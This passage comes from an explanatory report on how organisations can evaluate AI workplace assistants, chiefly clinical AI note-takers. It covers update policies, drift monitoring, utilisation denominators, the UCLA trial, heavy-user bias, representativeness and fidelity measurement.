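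An update can change compliance too. If a new version is slower and staff give up on it, dropping them from the analysis would hide harm caused by the update. The logs should therefore show use by date so that researchers can compare it with the record of updates. The guidelines are new, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

### Three policies for updates

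Before the trial starts, the evaluator has to decide what will happen when the vendor releases an update. The organisation can freeze the version, allow updates and log them, or treat the service as the thing under test, whatever model runs it.

To freeze the version, the organisation gets the vendor to keep one model and configuration running until the trial ends. The trial then estimates the effect of that version, and any change in the effect over time must come from the staff or their work. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted providers to guarantee fixed versions throughout a study, but a small customer may not be able to get such a guarantee. Even with one, the vendor might change a filter around the model. An evaluator can check for changes by running the same few dozen test cases through the assistant every week and comparing the answers.

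Freezing the assistant's version creates two further problems. The protocol must still allow security and safety fixes, because keeping the assistant unchanged does not justify leaving a known danger in place. The vendor may also have stopped selling the frozen version by the time the results are available.

If the organisation allows updates and logs them, the trial estimates the average effect of all the versions that staff used. Paskov and colleagues point out that the effect of updates on the comparison depends on how they arrive. If everyone with the assistant gets an update at once, the comparison with the other group can remain fair, although the system being tested has changed. If some people get it earlier than others, members of the same group are using different versions. The log should therefore show when each update reached each site, as well as when the vendor released it.

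With those dates, researchers can compare the assistant's effect before and after an update. But the weeks were not randomly assigned to either version, and other changes may have happened at the same time, as they did when Penda repaired AI Consult. To measure the update's effect, the organisation has to withhold it from a random half of users, which is possible only if the vendor can run two versions at once.

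When a trial tests the service itself, the protocol might define the intervention as "the vendor's note-taker under this contract". The trial then estimates the effect of subscribing to the service during the study period. This comes closest to the choice an employer faces, since few vendors sell an assistant that never changes. However, the result applies to next year only if the service gets no worse, which no trial can establish in advance.

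A log of updates is still necessary under this policy. Without one, if a six-month trial found no benefit, nobody could tell whether the product was useless or whether a bad update in the third month had spoiled a good one.

For most organisations, the service is the right thing to test, with everything they control kept fixed, such as the trigger, the data and the approval rule. Freezing the model as well is worth the trouble when the assistant acts without approval or when its mistakes could seriously hurt someone. In those cases, evidence that one version is safe is not enough to show that the next one is.

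### Drift monitoring at the University of Wisconsin

Drift is a change in the assistant's behaviour, or in its measured effects, during a study. The University of Wisconsin's health system had to watch for drift because the vendor of its licensed AI note-taker could update the tool at any time. Afshar and Baumann, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, say the team got no notice of updates and could not assume the tool worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2. They advise teams that can't control drift to try to track it.

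*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes the tracking system, which the team built during a preparatory phase with 20 clinicians, before a stepped-wedge trial with 66. It works as follows:

1. A dashboard combines data from the medical record with data from the vendor's software. The team follows the time clinicians spend on notes, the time they work outside scheduled hours, and utilisation, which is the share of eligible notes completed with the assistant. The trial's main outcome was clinicians' well-being, so the team could check these metrics repeatedly without looking at the main result.
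2. The team examines each metric over a rolling two-week window, so old data drop out as new data come in.
3. A difference-in-differences test compares the change in visits where the assistant drafted the note with the change in visits where it did not. The statistical model allows for each clinician's usual level.
4. If the two changes differ by more than chance would readily explain, the system raises a flag. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of tests grows.
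5. A flag starts a root-cause analysis, in which researchers and the staff who run the software look for what changed. The flag itself does not show whether the cause was a vendor update, a new template or something else in the clinic.

The following example shows the arithmetic. All its numbers are invented. A clinic network checks how many minutes clinicians spend on each note:

| Average minutes per note (invented) | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Change |
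|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with the assistant | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Visits without it | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

Notes written with the assistant took 1.5 minutes longer than a fortnight earlier. Something other than the assistant might have caused some of that increase, such as a flu outbreak that brought in sicker patients. We can estimate this general change from the 0.5-minute increase in note time for the other visits. Subtracting it gives the difference-in-differences, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 minute.

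Suppose each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.2 minutes, meaning it would typically vary by about that much through chance. If the averages are independent, the standard error of the result is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 minutes. The estimate is therefore 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. Because the network tests three metrics, it divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three (the Bonferroni correction). The result is below the new threshold of 0.017, so it raises a flag.

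Staff investigate and find that the vendor installed an update on the first day of week 3, and that the average draft has since grown from 300 to 450 words. Clinicians are spending the extra minute shortening the drafts. The network asks the vendor for a shorter format and checks whether the time falls again over the next two weeks.

The method assumes that both kinds of visit would have changed by the same amount if the assistant had stayed the same. This assumption can fail when clinicians choose when to use the assistant. If they stopped using it for simple visits, the average time for the remaining notes would rise even though the software had not changed. Investigators should check the mix of visits before attributing the rise to a change by the vendor.

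A strict threshold can miss real changes. Over a 24-week trial, testing three metrics every fortnight makes 36 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0014. The invented update would then have gone unnoticed. A threshold that strict suits a published claim, but a looser one makes more sense here because a false alarm takes up only some staff time. Comparing each fortnight only with the previous one can also miss a slow drift. If notes took 0.2 minutes longer each fortnight, no single comparison would raise a flag, yet the total increase would exceed 2 minutes by the end of the trial. Comparing each fortnight with the first as well would catch this.

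The three metrics did not capture the most striking problem in Wisconsin's preparatory phase. The model was working normally, but the note template introduced with the assistant no longer displayed the diagnoses that clinicians had entered for the visit, so the share of diagnosis codes that the note supported fell from 79% to 35%. Professional coders found this by reading notes, and accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained users. An evaluator who monitors only time and use could miss a fall in quality this large.

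The coders spent nearly 600 hours on their reviews, so the team built a language-model checker. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports a correlation of 0.97 between the checker's results and the coders'. The two sets of scores rose and fell together, but were not necessarily equal. An organisation that uses such a checker should also keep the checker at one version, or a change in it may look like a change in the notes.

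Wisconsin's data also show that the 80% example in guideline 13 would be a demanding compliance standard. Median utilisation in the preparatory phase was 65.4%, so a typical clinician would not have met it.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

People often complain that a newer model will have replaced the one in the trial before anyone can read the results. Bean and colleagues, for example, published more than a year after they finished collecting data. Paskov and colleagues say that a rigorous study of long, realistic tasks can take months or years, and that both the tool and the question may change in that time.

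Repeating a trial for each new model is expensive because, unlike a benchmark, a trial needs new participants every time. One interviewee said that a repeat six months later would not isolate the effect of the new model, because people would have become more familiar with AI by then. It may also become harder to find people willing to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* cites a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had kept some tasks out of a study because they did not want to do them without AI.

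The complaint that a trial tested an old model is most damaging when vendors apply it selectively. A vendor can dismiss an unfavourable trial for this reason, but quote a favourable trial of an old model as if it applied to the new one. If customers accept both, no trial can count against a product, and the staff who took part have wasted their time.

The interviews are weaker evidence about workplaces than about other settings. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers and spoke to 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed examined whether AI could help people do serious harm, a question that rarely arises in a hospital or call centre. Paskov and colleagues also classed interpreting results across models and over time as a familiar problem for which existing methods remain largely adequate.

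Some findings still apply after the model changes because they concern the work around it. A better model would not have solved the problems of late note-writing at Penda or the separate data-transfer tool in Beijing. Effect sizes are less likely to hold, and even findings about workflow can stop applying if an assistant starts to do the task itself. For example, a study of how carefully doctors check drafts would be of little use for an assistant that files notes without a doctor's approval.

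Trials can also be faster than critics assume. Penda finished collecting data in 11 weeks, because the medical record already held most of what it needed. Wisconsin's health system was already surveying its clinicians' well-being, so the researchers could calculate the sample size from past results and use the same survey as their main outcome. The trial was scheduled to end about nine months after the first licences. An organisation that runs its own trial can act on the results as soon as it has analysed them, so delays in publication matter mainly to outsiders.

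One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a further opportunity in phased launches. Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so comparing early and late groups takes few extra resources. The comparison is more convincing if groups get the tool in random order. A short trial, though, cannot measure slow outcomes such as staff turnover or loss of skill.

Organisations can plan to test again when the assistant changes. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next one, so that nobody has to work without AI. An employer could give the new version to a random half of its users for a month and measure the same outcomes as in the original trial. This would show only whether the new version is better than the old one. To estimate the new version's benefit over having no assistant, researchers would have to add the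 result to that of the first trial, and the uncertainty would grow with each addition.

Two versions of an assistant will usually differ less in outcomes than having an assistant differs from having none, so comparing versions takes a larger trial. Few organisations could run one for every update. The original protocol can instead list the changes that require a new trial, such as a different model family or new authority to act without approval, and leave smaller updates to routine monitoring.

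## Measuring who the assistant reaches and how often it is used

Once the protocol defines the assistant, the evaluator has to find out how much of the organisation's work involves it and who does that work. Two lists from implementation science set out what to measure.

### RE-AIM and Proctor's outcomes

The Beijing team used RE-AIM for its lung-nodule software, a framework that Russell Glasgow and colleagues proposed in 1999 for judging public health programmes. *Assessing PRISM context domains and RE-AIM outcomes* (Glasgow, Ford and colleagues, 2025) describes reach and adoption as the same idea at two levels. Reach concerns the patients or customers who receive something, and adoption concerns the staff and sites that provide it. Implementation covers fidelity, adaptation and cost.

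In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues published a list of eight implementation outcomes, distinct from patient outcomes. Much of the list overlaps with RE-AIM, but it adds three judgements about a tool. A surgeon may like an AI note-taker (acceptability) but find it a poor fit for a ward round with five people talking (appropriateness). A clinic without suitable phones cannot run it (feasibility).

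| What to find out | RE-AIM | Proctor's list | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients or visits does the assistant reach? | Reach | Penetration | Usage logs, matched to a list of all visits |
| Which sites and staff start using it? | Adoption | Adoption | Usage logs, matched to a staff list |
| Do people use it as planned? | Implementation | Fidelity | Logs and checks of the work |
| What does it cost to introduce? | Implementation | Implementation cost | Invoices and records of staff time |
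| Does use last? | Maintenance | Sustainability | Logs from after the support ends |
| Do staff like it, does it suit the work, and can the site run it? | No separate heading | Acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility | Surveys and interviews |
| Do results improve? | Effectiveness | Outside the eight | Work records and surveys |

Logs are the best source for counts, because they cover everyone and don't rely on memory. The evaluator still has to define "use". In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) counted a visit as use if its note contained any AI-generated characters. By that rule, a doctor who kept one sentence of the draft counts the same as one who kept all of it. Counting every recording a doctor started would probably give a higher figure.

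Usage logs do not record why someone stopped using an assistant or never started. For *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, researchers interviewed 25 physicians and deliberately included seven who had never used the note-taker. Only three of the seven expected to feel very uncomfortable with it, and two expected to feel very comfortable, so discomfort cannot be the whole explanation. All seven split their time about equally between clinics and hospital wards. Of the physicians who had tried the tool, one usually copied forward the previous note and had to delete what the software added. Another gave the tool back because it slowed the work down. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, so the interviews can identify reasons for not using the tool but cannot establish how common they are.

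### How the denominator decides the figure

Suppose a network has ten clinics, each with ten clinicians who see 100 patients a week. Six clinics adopt an assistant, half of their clinicians use it, and those clinicians use it in 70% of their visits. The assistant is used in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21% of the network's visits, though a vendor that counted only those clinicians' visits could truthfully report "70% utilisation".

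| Denominator | Visits per week | Share with the assistant (2,100 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to clinicians who use it | 3,000 | 70% |
| All visits at the six clinics | 6,000 | 35% |
| All visits in the network | 10,000 | 21% |

A colleague who coaches the current users needs the 70% usage rate for those users' visits, while a manager who pays for licences across the network needs the 21% rate for all visits. If the assistant saves a minute each time it is used, the network gains 2,100 minutes a week from its 10,000 visits. Applying the 70% rate to all visits would give 7,000 minutes, which overstates the gain.

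The separate factors also show how much each improvement would raise the total. Raising current users' rate of use from 70% to 90% would bring the total to 27%. Getting the other half of the clinicians at the six clinics to use the assistant as much as their colleagues do would bring it to 42%. Multiplying the factors works only because every clinician in the example sees the same number of patients. With real data, counting the visits directly is safer.

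Published figures can shift just as much depending on which clinicians are counted. In the California pilot that Wright, Seaters and DeLemos ran to satisfy the labour unions, 15 nurse practitioners and physician assistants used a note-taker in 5,403 of 8,100 visits, or 66.7%. Their 98 colleagues outside the pilot handled another 32,983 visits in the same 11 weeks, so the tool was used in about 13% of the whole group's visits. The 13% doesn't indicate failure, because nobody had offered those colleagues the tool. But the 66.7% comes from a small, optional pilot in primary care, so it is a poor forecast of use by everyone else.

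Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville switched on a note-taker for more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. It measured use against the widest denominator, all visit notes, including those of clinicians who never tried the tool. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20.1% of these notes involved the tool in the last week of March. Adoption by then was about 51% counting the 1,223 clinicians who had used it at least once, or 43% counting only the 1,032 who had used it in the previous 30 days.

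The same rollout looked much better in a survey, where 90.9% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the note-taker. Vanderbilt sent the survey only to people who had used the tool, and 209 of 947 replied. The 90.9% therefore represents 190 people, about 8% of the clinicians who had access.

### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that Paul Lukac and colleagues ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use one of two AI note-takers, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual. The method of randomisation kept the three groups similar in time spent on notes, burnout and the number of days a week physicians saw patients.

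UCLA was choosing a product for its whole health system and would have introduced one with or without a study. Its registry entry, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, explains that the team randomised because a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the tools' effects with those of the December holidays and longer-term trends. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without an assistant also became 18 seconds faster, so a before-and-after comparison would have made Nabla's effect look nearly twice as large as it was.

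The main outcome was the change in time spent writing each note. The table compares each tool with usual care and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which physicians used it | 29.5% of 23,653 | 33.5% of 24,696 |
| Time per note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) |
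| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

Nabla saved time, but the interval for DAX includes both no saving and a saving about as large as Nabla's. The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports a direct comparison, in which Nabla users spent 7.8% less time per note than DAX users (interval 15.5% to 0.1% less). This is weak evidence for choosing one product over the other. Physicians reported that both tools "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, and the trial recorded one mild safety event.

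The burnout results are harder to interpret. Burnout improved at least as much among DAX users as among Nabla users, even though DAX users saved no detectable time. They may have felt relief because they had less to remember during a visit. Physicians who had hoped for a note-taker, and knew they had been given one, may also have answered the surveys more positively. The trial cannot separate these explanations, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the burnout findings.

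The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* includes the UCLA trial among 13 studies of note-takers. Its 95% prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting, include the possibility of no effect, so a hospital cannot assume that a note-taker will reduce burnout.

### What low use does to the average effect

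The UCLA physicians had an assistant available for every eligible visit and used it in about a third of them. The trial's main result is an average over all those visits. If a note-taking assistant saves 60 seconds per visit when physicians use it, and they use it in 30% of visits, the average saving across all visits is 18 seconds. A small average can come from a weak tool or a good one that people seldom use, and the two call for different decisions.

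Low use also makes an effect harder to detect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the saving per use is the same, a trial in which people use the assistant in 30% of visits therefore needs about 1 ÷ 0.3² = 11 times as many participants as one in which they use it every time. A sample size based on a vendor's figure for keen users will be far too small.

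Physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla, so low use does not explain DAX's result. Average use also doesn't show which physicians used the tool. Use in a third of visits could mean that every physician used it for one patient in three, or that a third of the physicians used it for every patient. In the first case the evaluator should ask which visits the tool does not suit, and in the second why most physicians never took it up. A field evaluation should therefore report the distribution of use across staff as well as the mean.

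UCLA's average is the right estimate of what the rollout would achieve with similar physicians and support, but it is a poor guide to the tool's effect in visits where physicians use it. Estimating that effect requires further assumptions, and the most common shortcut, comparing heavy users with light users, is misleading.

### Why heavy users are a misleading comparison

A larger study by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, followed clinicians at five US academic health systems for more than two years. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports that 21% of the 8,581 clinicians adopted an AI note-taker. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than non-adopters, a drop of 10%, and completed about half a visit more per week. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they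 spent in patient records outside working hours.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians who used an AI scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time. Only 32% of users, or about 7% of all clinicians in the study, used it that often. Rotenstein concluded that health systems should help clinicians become comfortable enough to use the tool often.

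Encouraging light users to use the tool more may help them, but a comparison with heavy users doesn't establish this, because use wasn't randomly assigned. People who find that the tool saves them time keep using it, and people it slows down stop, so heavy use can be a result of the benefit as well as a cause. Pushing people to use a tool that slows them down could make their days longer.

How often people use the tool also explains some of the pattern. Suppose a note-taker saves everyone 70 seconds per use. A doctor who uses it for 12 of 20 patients saves 14 minutes a day, while one who uses it for three saves 3.5 minutes. The first doctor saves four times as much time without being any better at using it. Preiksaitis and colleagues found similar savings per use in Stanford's emergency department, where heavier users saved 71.6 seconds per visit with the tool and lighter users saved 64.2,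 a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the heavier users included anyone who used the tool in at least 18.2% of visits, which is a low threshold.

The Stanford study also shows how the choice of visits can distort a comparison. Doctors decided patient by patient whether to switch the note-taker on, and tended to use it for younger and less seriously ill patients. Notes took an average of 173 seconds with the tool and 254 without it. Adjusting for the patient, the area of the department and the doctor's own habits reduced the gap from 81 seconds to 72.6. Preiksaitis and colleagues then checked tasks that a note-taker should not affect, such as entering orders. If doctors had saved the tool for easy patients, these tasks would also have taken less time in those visits, and for the most part they did not. This check is useful, and any organisation with similar logs could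 repeat it, but it cannot rule out that doctors picked visits whose notes would have been short anyway.

A pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group with 70 clinics, shows the limits of analysing only heavy users. Harvey, Morita and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), gave an AI note-taker to 80 volunteers, of whom 79 completed three months. They defined high use as using the tool for at least 60% of notes, which 45 people did. Among those 45, the average time on notes per appointment fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes, or 21%. The paper does not give the same log data for the 34 people who used the tool less, so high and low users cannot be compared, although readers could easily mistake the result for such a comparison.

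If those 34 started from the same average and saved no time, the average saving across the whole pilot would be 1.51 × 45 ÷ 79 = 0.86 minutes, or about 12%. If the tool slowed some of them down, the saving would be smaller. The pilot also had no comparison group, and UCLA's physicians without an assistant sped up over much the same winter.

The Hawaiian surveys, which covered all 79 people, suggested a larger drop in after-hours work than the logs did. Before the pilot, 25 people reported spending eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only 6 did. In the logs, the high users' after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could easily be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues note that the two sources cover different people, but suspect that the clinicians also misjudged their time. Vanderbilt's respondents estimated that they saved six minutes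 per visit, which is longer than UCLA's physicians took to write a whole note before they had any assistant. Surveys can show whether people feel less burdened, but evaluators should use the logs to measure time.

A fairer way to find out who benefits is to divide staff by something known before the trial, such as their specialty or how long their notes used to take, and compare the randomised groups within each division. Dividing them by how much they use the assistant doesn't work even in a randomised trial, because nobody in the comparison group has the assistant, so there are no heavy users there to compare with those in the other group.

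### Representativeness

A report of reach should describe who was reached as well as how many. Glasgow and colleagues asked 348 people planning or running health programmes to rate how likely their programmes were to succeed. They gave lower ratings for reaching or helping all groups fairly than for overall success, though the gap was small for reach. These ratings were opinions, and an organisation with usage logs can get better evidence by comparing the visits that involved the assistant with all eligible visits.

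Stanford's published counts break down use of the note-taker by setting and language. Doctors used it in about 40% of telemedicine visits but only 10% of visits in the main emergency department. The shares were almost equal for English and Spanish speakers, at 18.6% and 17.4%. The overall figure of 18.2% alone would not have shown the difference between settings or the similarity between language groups.

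Much of the selection happens before anyone opens the assistant. UCLA recruited physicians through department-wide emails and recommendations from managers. Of the 313 people recruited, 238 qualified. Trainees and nurses could not take part. According to the protocol for a follow-on analysis, UCLA's *AI Scribe Patient Experience Study* (2025), every physician also needed an Apple device because one of the vendors required it, and physicians who normally had a human note-taker agreed to work without one. In a pilot described in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, doctors had to own an iPhone to enter the draw for a licence. A hospital where half the staff carry Android phones would get lower adoption than these studies suggest, unless it bought Apple devices for them.

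Patients also drop out at several points. UCLA's follow-on analysis covers only visits in English, because the health system had not checked how well the tools translate. Its 749 patient surveys come from 36,235 eligible visits, about 2%, and patients who return surveys may differ from those who don't. Clinicians in Hawaii reported more trouble with the note-taker when the conversation was not in English. A hospital that serves many people who speak other languages should report reach separately for them, because the overall average could rise even if they get no benefit.

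Some patients decline to be recorded. UCLA staff counted these refusals and found that fewer than 10% of patients declined. The Hawaiian pilot did not record refusals, so nobody can tell whether clinicians who rarely used the tool disliked it or had reluctant patients. The law can exclude other patients. Wright, Seaters and DeLemos explain that their staff could not use the note-taker in visits about abortion, contraception, fertility or gender-affirming care. Such visits should not count against a clinician's utilisation, since the clinician had no choice, but they belong in the denominator for reach because those patients might have benefited.

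Neither the California hospital nor its vendor recorded why clinicians left the tool off. Clinicians could give the reason at the end of a visit by tapping one of four answers: the patient declined, the visit was excluded, no device was available, or the clinician preferred not to use it. Asking them only one week a month would limit the nuisance.

### Detecting unofficial use of other AI tools

The approved assistant's logs do not record use of other AI tools, such as a chatbot on someone's own phone. If staff in the comparison group use such tools, the trial will underestimate the approved assistant's benefit over having no AI. In the group with the assistant, someone logged as a non-user may be working with AI all day.

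No single method detects all of this use. An IT department can count visits to well-known AI services from work computers, but the count misses use on personal phones and includes visits unrelated to work. The record system at Stanford stores how each piece of text entered a note, so an evaluator could look for a rise in long passages pasted from elsewhere. Many clinicians paste from their own old notes, however, so the evaluator should first compare each pasted passage with what the same clinician wrote before.

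Staff may not admit to breaking a rule, even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment avoids asking them directly. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk this week". The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I used an AI tool for work that my employer did not provide". Everyone reports only how many statements are true for them, so an answer from the second group reveals whether that person used such a tool only if it is zero or five. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of staff used an unofficial tool.

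This protection makes the estimate less precise. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 1, a survey of 200 people would give a range of 2% to 58% for the true share, and a survey of 1,000 would give about 18% to 42%. A small organisation will learn more from confidential interviews conducted by someone outside the management line.

Any of these methods can look like surveillance, which was one of the unions' main worries in California. The evaluator should agree with staff beforehand to use the data only to interpret the trial, report them only for whole groups, and get managers to promise not to discipline anyone over them. The evaluator should first measure both groups before the assistant arrives, so as to notice any later rise in the comparison group in time to ask what those staff are using and why.

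## Measuring fidelity and changes to the workflow

Evaluators need to measure fidelity, the degree to which the tool and its users do what was planned. A usage log is not enough, because it counts any visit in which an AI note-taker ran, even if the draft left out the diagnosis and the doctor signed it without reading it. The software and the staff need separate measurements because either can fail without the other.

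Delivery fidelity is whether the assistant produces what it should. A note-taker's draft, for example, should contain every diagnosis and drug discussed and nothing that wasn't said. Use fidelity is whether people do their part, such as asking the patient's permission and correcting the draft before signing. The faulty note template in Wisconsin was a failure of delivery fidelity, whereas Penda's left-in-red rate measured use fidelity.

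Suppose drafts are complete in 80% of visits and doctors check 60% of drafts. If completeness and checking are unrelated, 48% of visits go entirely to plan, and in 8% an incomplete draft enters the record unchecked. Those 8% matter most for safety. That share would be higher if doctors skipped the check after long, complicated visits, when drafts are more likely to be incomplete. The evaluator should therefore measure delivery and use on the same visits.

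### Carroll's framework

Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, equate fidelity with adherence to the designers' plan, and divide adherence into four parts:

- Content is what the programme is meant to deliver, such as a treatment, a skill or, for a note-taker, the required parts of a note.
- Coverage is whether everyone who should receive the programme does, which is much the same as reach.
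- Frequency is how often people receive it compared with the plan.
- Duration is how long it lasts compared with the plan.

They also list four moderators that make adherence easier or harder: the programme's complexity, the support staff get, the quality of delivery and how participants respond. In one study they cite, family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. By that logic, staff should be more likely to follow "compare every dose with the prescription before signing" than "review the draft". *Implementation fidelity in a complex intervention promoting psychosocial well-being following stroke* uses a later version of the framework that adds recruitment and context.

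Evaluators measure all this to avoid what they call a Type III error, which is blaming a programme for poor results when staff never fully delivered it. At a residential treatment programme for adolescents with drug problems, staff logged their hours and turned out to be providing only about half the prescribed time, so a trial there would not have tested the programme as designed.

The framework fits an AI assistant less well. Carroll and colleagues describe a parenting course of thirteen sessions, each with set materials. Trained coders watched videotapes and scored how closely the teaching matched the course model. A generative assistant writes something new each time, so an evaluator cannot tell from its design what it delivered. The evaluator has to read a sample of outputs and check them against a list of what every output must achieve, however it is worded.

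Carroll and colleagues also treat quality as an influence on adherence rather than a part of it. That makes sense for a teacher who covers all the material in a dull voice, but an AI draft that lists the right drug at the wrong dose has failed, so the definition of content should include accuracy. Duration can also be a misleading measure of adherence, because a doctor who spends longer with a draft may be correcting it.

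### A voice assistant that left out steps

Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, measured delivery in detail. They built ARC, a GPT-4o-based voice assistant that guides older adults through short conversations about their health and habits. Each of the six session types had a protocol listing its structural steps and its "evidence-based components", which are techniques from established therapies and assessments. ARC could choose its own words as long as it covered both.

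The team recruited 98 people aged 65 or over online and analysed data from the 80 who completed all three days of the study. Participants talked to ARC at home on a tablet, in two sessions a day of about six minutes each. On five-point scales, average daily ratings ranged from 3.63 to 3.93 for usefulness and from 3.74 to 3.83 for intention to use the system. The team kept 473 sessions and scored 449 of them for fidelity.

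| Type of session | Structural steps delivered | Evidence-based components delivered | Evidence-based components left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two check-ins, on mood and on memory | 94–95% | 91–92% | 8–9% |
| Exploring Your Past (reminiscence) | 89.0% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Memory and Thinking Skills | 68.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Social Wellness | 72.6% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Physical Wellness | 69.5% | 54.1% | 45.9% |

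ARC therefore left out nearly half the active ingredients of the session on physical health. The protocols called for steps such as drawing out a person's own reasons to change and agreeing on a plan of action. A friendly chat about walking can seem complete without either step. If the team had then measured fitness and found no improvement, they could not have known whether the method had failed or ARC had not delivered it.

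ARC also strayed from the protocol in about 10% of its turns. In the physical health session, the rate rose from 3% in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% around two-thirds of the way through. Viranda and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because their labels for straying were less reliable than those for omissions. They suggest having software track which steps remain, instead of relying on the prompt alone.

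Users' impressions were also a poor guide to personalisation. Participants generally agreed that ARC tailored the conversation to them, but its replies to each participant were only very slightly closer to that person's background information than to other participants'.

The study had no comparison group and did not measure health. Its ratings come from people who stayed to the end, most of whom had used AI chatbots before. The underlying model dates from late 2024, and a newer one might well omit less. An evaluator would still need to check the transcripts, since a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem in ARC.

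### Which functions 34 counsellors used

In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) studied how staff use an assistant, which is the other half of fidelity. CAIA works alongside the emails between a counsellor and a client. Five of its functions extract information: a subject line, the client's goals, a history of the exchange, the client's current situation and a diagram of the people in the client's life. Two others interpret the case by offering hypotheses about relationships and suggesting methods for the next step. Counsellors open whichever panels they want and write their own replies.

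For four weeks, 34 professional counsellors in Germany used CAIA while 13 trained students played clients based on case descriptions. They produced 36 email threads and 321 messages. The team logged panel use for 31 counsellors because the other three declined tracking.

Counsellors opened the suggestions panel most often (190 of 1,128 panel openings, or 16.8%), followed by the hypotheses panel (15.8%). The preference was modest, since an equal split among the eight panels, including two ordinary tools for notes and highlighting, would have given each 12.5%. It was clearer while counsellors were writing, when one of the two interpretive panels was open in 25.7% of typing sessions, compared with 17.6% for the information panels. The logs do not record whether counsellors were reading the open panels.

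Of the counsellors' 15 written comments on the diagram, 14 were negative, because it assigned people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. Its use fell as the cases went on. The hypotheses received seven negative comments and three positive ones, but counsellors kept opening them. Steigerwald and colleagues infer that even a hypothesis a counsellor rejects can prompt useful reflection. That may be right, but they had also asked the counsellors to explore the tools and record feedback, so the log may overstate adoption by including times when counsellors opened a panel to criticise it.

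The simulated clients limit the result further. With 36 threads among 34 counsellors, each handled about one case and sent about four replies in a month. A counsellor with twenty waiting clients might never open a panel. Students may also describe their troubles differently from people in distress, and a poor suggestion could not harm them. Simulation was a sensible precaution with an untried tool, but it does not show whether counsellors would use CAIA in their normal work or whether clients would benefit.

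### Eye screening in Thailand

An older study shows how a real workload can change a plan. Google developed software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Like the lung-nodule software in Beijing, it is not an assistant, but clinics using it faced problems that could also arise with one.

In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. A deep learning system with an accuracy above 90% was meant to assess the images within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues spent eight months observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics that were trying the system.

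The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The software's designers had set a minimum image quality to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. If each patient needs one usable photograph per eye, a rejection rate of 20% per image affects between 20% and 40% of patients, depending on how often both of a patient's images are rejected.

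Slow connections were another obstacle. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

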